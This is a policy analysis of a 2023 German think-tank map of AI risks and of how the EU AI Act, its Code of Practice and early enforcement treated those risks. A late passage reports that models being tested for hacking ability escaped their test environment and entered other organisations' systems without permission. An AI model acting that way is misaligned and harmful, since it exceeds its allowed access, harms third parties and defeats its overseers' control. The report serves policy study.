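| Concentration of power | Systemic | Systemic | Power |
| Environmental harm | Not covered | Systemic | Environment |

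Classifying privacy risks depends heavily on the classifier's judgement. A model that recites somebody's medical record has malfunctioned, but an industry that collects personal data on a huge scale can threaten privacy even if every model works as intended. The systemic category has also changed. The interim report included the environment, copyright and a global "AI divide", while in the 2026 edition Bengio and colleagues discuss only labour markets and human autonomy under that heading. That edition has a narrower focus, so the missing subjects have not necessarily become less important.

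Ideological homogenisation is the most distinctive of the brief's systemic risks, because neither edition has a section on it. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* cites the brief's executive summary for this risk, as well as for the centralisation of power and societal disruption.

Uuk and colleagues instead used the brief to help choose search terms for their review, which began with 1,781 documents and ended with 86. It was one of eight main papers they consulted for this purpose, so it had a small part in determining which literature they found. Their taxonomy does not rank its categories either. It lists them alphabetically because their relative importance may vary with context and time.

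### A score of nine out of 24

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) makes the most systematic comparison. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents, including the brief, into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The brief covers six of the seven domains, or 86%, compared with an average of 67%. It covers nine subdomains, slightly more than the average of eight. The interim report covers 11, the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues covers 18, and the broadest document covers 20.

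The map calls itself comprehensive, but by this count it is only a little broader than a typical one. The count leaves out risks that the brief covers. It treats privacy and security as a missing domain, although Maham and Küspert discuss leaks of personal data and attacks that get around a model's safeguards. The subdomains for emotional dependence on AI, declining job quality and AI systems that pursue their own goals are also blank, though the brief discusses all three.

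The coding method probably explains the gaps. Slattery and colleagues assigned each risk to the single most relevant subdomain, even if it fitted several. The brief treats "Misinformation and Privacy Violations" as one risk, and the coder seems to have filed it under false information. If the brief had put the same text under two separate headings, it would probably have been counted as covering a tenth subdomain and the seventh domain. Because the brief names only nine risks, it could hardly be counted as covering many more than nine subdomains under this rule.

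The score is therefore a rough measure of the range of a document's headings. It does not measure the quality of the evidence or how likely and severe the risks are. A single reviewer coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would code them the same way.

The brief is not among the repository's 20 most cited documents, the last of which had 122 citations in November 2025. That list leaves out seven reports by organisations because Google Scholar did not index them, so the brief could still have more than 122 citations.

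Environmental harm is the clearest of the blanks that are real omissions. The brief mentions the environment only when it quotes the European Parliament's proposed rules, and it never discusses the electricity, water or materials that AI consumes. It charts the rapid growth in the computing power used for training, but treats this as a barrier to competition. In the repository, 38% of the documents cover environmental harm, so the subject was not obscure. The map also omits autonomous weapons, and its chapter on misuse omits sexual deepfakes.

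The map also leaves out harms that arise when many AI agents interact, and the possibility that AI systems themselves deserve moral consideration. These gaps are easier to excuse because only 7% of the documents in the repository cover the first topic and 3% the second, and most of those appeared after the brief.

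## What did it ask of European policymakers, and did they use it?

Maham and Küspert wanted the AI Act to place duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models, because they did not expect these companies to control the risks by themselves. They argue that developers may be the only ones who can reduce many of the risks, since outsiders lack the necessary expertise, access to the technology and information about training. Yet much of the harm would fall on users, companies that build on the models and society, so developers may neglect it if they set their own rules.

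The argument is convincing for unreliable models and for misuse. If a model helps people make a biological weapon, its developer can retrain it or block such requests, while a company that builds on the model can do much less. The argument is weaker for the risks that the brief calls systemic. No developer can prepare a country's workforce for new jobs, and a dominant company is poorly suited to reducing its own dominance.

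This may be why Maham and Küspert call the Act a "cornerstone" and ask for more than rules on providers. They suggest five further measures:

- teaching the public and people in positions of power about AI
- redistribution of income or wealth
- an industrial policy that favours trustworthy AI
- money for research into AI safety and ethics
- agreements between countries

The 2023 map presented the European Commission's 2024–2029 term as an opportunity to make AI a strategic priority, with national governments and international forums complementing the Commission's work. It estimated that the AI Act would apply only after two or three years, and mentioned voluntary commitments as a way to bridge the gap.

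The advice is very general. Maham and Küspert offer the five measures as examples, in a single sentence, without budgets or an order of priority. They draft no legal text, and where they describe concrete duties they quote the Parliament's proposals of June 2023. They set no threshold for deciding which models need stricter rules, though they give a reason for one, which is that abilities and risks tend to grow with a model's size, and larger models take more computing power to train. The brief offered negotiators arguments for the Parliament's text but little help with the wording. Brakel and Uuk, by contrast, had taken sides on disputed details such as who should carry out the conformity assessment.

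### What the EU adopted

Support for direct rules was less secure than it looked in July 2023. According to Euronews (2024), France, Germany and Italy came to see rules for the underlying models as premature and feared they would hurt European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Parliament worried more about market concentration and fundamental rights, and wanted a comprehensive framework. The political agreement of 8 December 2023 kept direct duties for developers, so the brief's main request became law.

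The final Act has two levels of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for the authorities and downstream companies, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. This partly addresses the problem of inherited flaws described in the brief. A downstream company still cannot repair the model, but it learns more about what it is building on. The AI Office has also opened a channel for downstream companies to report model providers they believe have broken the rules.

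According to the European Commission, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission of these models, evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs. This test is convenient because a developer can estimate the number before training is complete, but it does not measure how dangerous the model is.

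According to *From Code to Compliance*, a 2025 paper that Prović wrote with Lisa Soder for interface, SNV's successor, about 33 models exceeded the threshold in July 2025. The experts who drafted the EU's guidance had meant the strictest duties to apply to 5 to 15 providers. Prović sees a notable discrepancy between these figures, but the first is a number of models and the second a number of providers. If each provider had three such models, the 33 models would belong to 11 providers, which is within the intended range.

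The guidance is the Code of Practice, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025. The Act requires providers to assess systemic risks but doesn't specify exactly how, so the Code describes procedures they can follow. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and the chapter on safety and security is for the makers of the most advanced models.

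Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that refuses must show in another way that it obeys the law. Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) told members of the European Parliament in *The European Union's AI code of practice* that OpenAI and Mistral had signed and Meta had refused. The safety chapter requires a company to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test its model at set points during development, and compare the results with its limits before going ahead.

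Prović notes that this resembles safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already drawn up. Self-governance had therefore produced more than a reader might infer from the brief's argument. But the companies' policies lacked an outside authority that could demand evidence and impose fines.

### Where the nine risks ended up

Recital 110 explains most clearly what the Act means by "systemic risk", though it only guides the reading of the Act and does not create duties. The text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 110*, lists many possible harms, from major accidents to the spread of discriminatory content. The Code's safety chapter is narrower and specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The table compares both with the brief's map and adds other parts of the Act that deal with the same harms.

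| Risk in the brief | Recital 110 | The Code's four specified risks | Other rules in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Named | Not included | Rules for AI in hiring, education and credit |
| Misinformation and privacy | Named | Not included | Labels for AI-generated content |
| Accidents | Named | Loss of control | Rules for AI in critical infrastructure |
| Cyber crime | Cyberattacks named, fraud not | Cyber offence | Labels for deepfakes |
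| Biosecurity | Named | Biological harm | None specific |
| Political misuse | Disinformation named, surveillance not | Harmful manipulation | Bans on some biometric surveillance |
| Economic power and inequality | Not named | Not included | None specific |
| Ideological homogenisation | Not named | Not included | None specific |
| Outpaced adaptation | Not named | Not included | Duty to tell users that they are talking to AI |

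Recital 110 of the AI Act leaves out only three of the brief's risks, the same three that the brief calls systemic. The brief uses "systemic" to describe where a risk comes from, while the Act uses it for risks that stem from a very capable or widely used model and could cause large-scale harm. Recital 110 treats misuse and poor reliability as conditions that influence systemic risk, so most of the risks in the brief's first two categories can be systemic under the Act.

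If a leading model helps someone make a biological weapon, that is a misuse risk in the brief and a systemic risk under the Act. If one company captured most of the market with a perfectly safe model, that would be a systemic risk in the brief, but the recital does not mention it. A reader who assumed the term meant the same thing in both could wrongly conclude that the Act's systemic-risk rules cover monopoly.

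Some overlap remains. The Commission notes that a model may also fall into the systemic group because of a significant impact on the EU's internal market. But its provider then has the same safety duties and does not have to give up any market share. The recital's list is also open-ended, so the AI Office could in principle consider harms the list omits.

The recital mentions discrimination and privacy, but their place is less certain than that suggests. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested when a draft of the Code made it "suddenly entirely voluntary" to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. However, in August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* listed threats to fundamental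 rights, alongside the Code's four specified risks, among the large-scale harms that the strictest duties address.

The Act addresses much everyday discrimination through its rules for particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan as high-risk. These rules make downstream companies partly responsible for preventing discrimination, though the brief described such companies as poorly placed to correct flaws in the underlying model.

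### A different focus after 2024

The EU amended the Act before most of these high-risk rules took effect. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. Parliament approved them in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval later that month.

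The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies need, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not requested such standards by then and was referring providers to the Code.

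The same amendments added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, effective from December 2026. The 2023 map does not cover this harm.

The Commission made AI a priority in its 2024–2029 term, but with a different emphasis than Maham and Küspert intended. Marcelin and Apraxine describe a turn towards competitiveness and less bureaucracy, with an action plan in April 2025 to make Europe a leading AI continent. The Commission presents this plan and its "AI Factories" as support for trustworthy AI, so the plan can count as the industrial policy that Maham and Küspert requested. It is debatable whether the plan puts trustworthiness or industry first.

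The record on international agreements is also mixed. The G7 countries agreed on principles for advanced AI, and companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, but both are voluntary. Prović sees the Code more as a way to give these emerging norms legal weight than as a means of exporting new European ones. That is a more modest role than the "Brussels effect" hoped for in the brief. The brief set no goals for education, redistribution or research funding, so governments' later actions in those areas can't be judged against it.

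### Enforcement has only just begun

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order a provider to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

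These are substantial powers for a small staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is about one person for each model Prović had counted above the threshold a year earlier.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. The requests went to dozens of companies, Boursorama reports in *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux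 développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, both companies disclosed that models being evaluated for their hacking abilities had left the test environment, reached the public internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. One of the victims was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

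Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. On 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could begin that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

These incidents are much better evidence for the brief's "accidents" than the threatening chatbot it cited in 2023. They also bear on its case against self-governance, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies did not keep the models inside the test environment. Legal duties were also in force by then, but the AI Office could not yet punish anyone for breaking them. The incidents therefore show that voluntary precautions can fail, but not whether the threat of a fine would have prevented the incidents.

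### Did anyone in Brussels use the map?

A citation in an official document would be the most direct evidence of use. A limited web search found no EU document that cites the brief, though the scholarly paper *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* does. The search did not cover the Council's papers, the German Bundestag, the press or the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's scientific service), so they may contain citations it missed.

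The Parliament briefing by Marcelin and Apraxine links to work by other think tanks but not to the map. This is weak evidence that policymakers didn't use the map, because the briefing concerns the 2025 Code and didn't particularly need a general survey of risks from two years earlier. Officials can also discuss a paper and use its arguments without citing it.

Testimony could fill that gap, for example if a negotiator recalled using the map to decide which risks the law should cover, but the same limited search found none.

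The only remaining evidence of influence is that the brief and the Act are similar. Both place duties on developers and deal with accidents, cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the Council and the Parliament had each proposed direct duties before the brief appeared, and Maham and Küspert quote the Parliament's version, so on this point the lawmakers clearly influenced the think tank.

The Act's systemic-risk category also has a well-documented origin outside the map. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the Commission and Spain, which then held the Council's presidency, guided the agreement that introduced it, and that the agreement drew on the Parliament's and the Council's own texts. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 had already used the phrase for harms spread through very large online platforms. Recital 110 itself refers to "international approaches" for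 weapons, hacking and loss of control. It would be odd for negotiators who borrowed the category from the map to omit all three risks that the map puts in it.

Küspert's later career is a more direct connection. She became a policy officer at the European AI Office, where she works on general-purpose AI and implementing the AI Act, according to the Bennett School's *Sabrina Küspert*, a University of Cambridge biography. Before that, she was on secondment to the Commission as an expert to negotiate the Act.

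The biography gives no dates, but the July 2023 brief describes her career without mentioning the Commission, so she probably joined the negotiations after the brief was published. Stiftung Mercator's *Sabrina Küspert* also lists her time at SNV as a previous position. A co-author of the map may therefore have helped to negotiate the law while parts of it were still undecided. The knowledge she would have brought came from years of work on AI policy, and neither biography connects the map with anything the Commission proposed.

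Maham joined Google DeepMind, one of the developers that the brief wanted the EU to regulate. *Pegah Maham*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists her in the company's Frontier Policy Development team, where she works on risk areas such as biosecurity. Both appointments show that employers valued the authors' expertise, but not that any European policymaker used their map.
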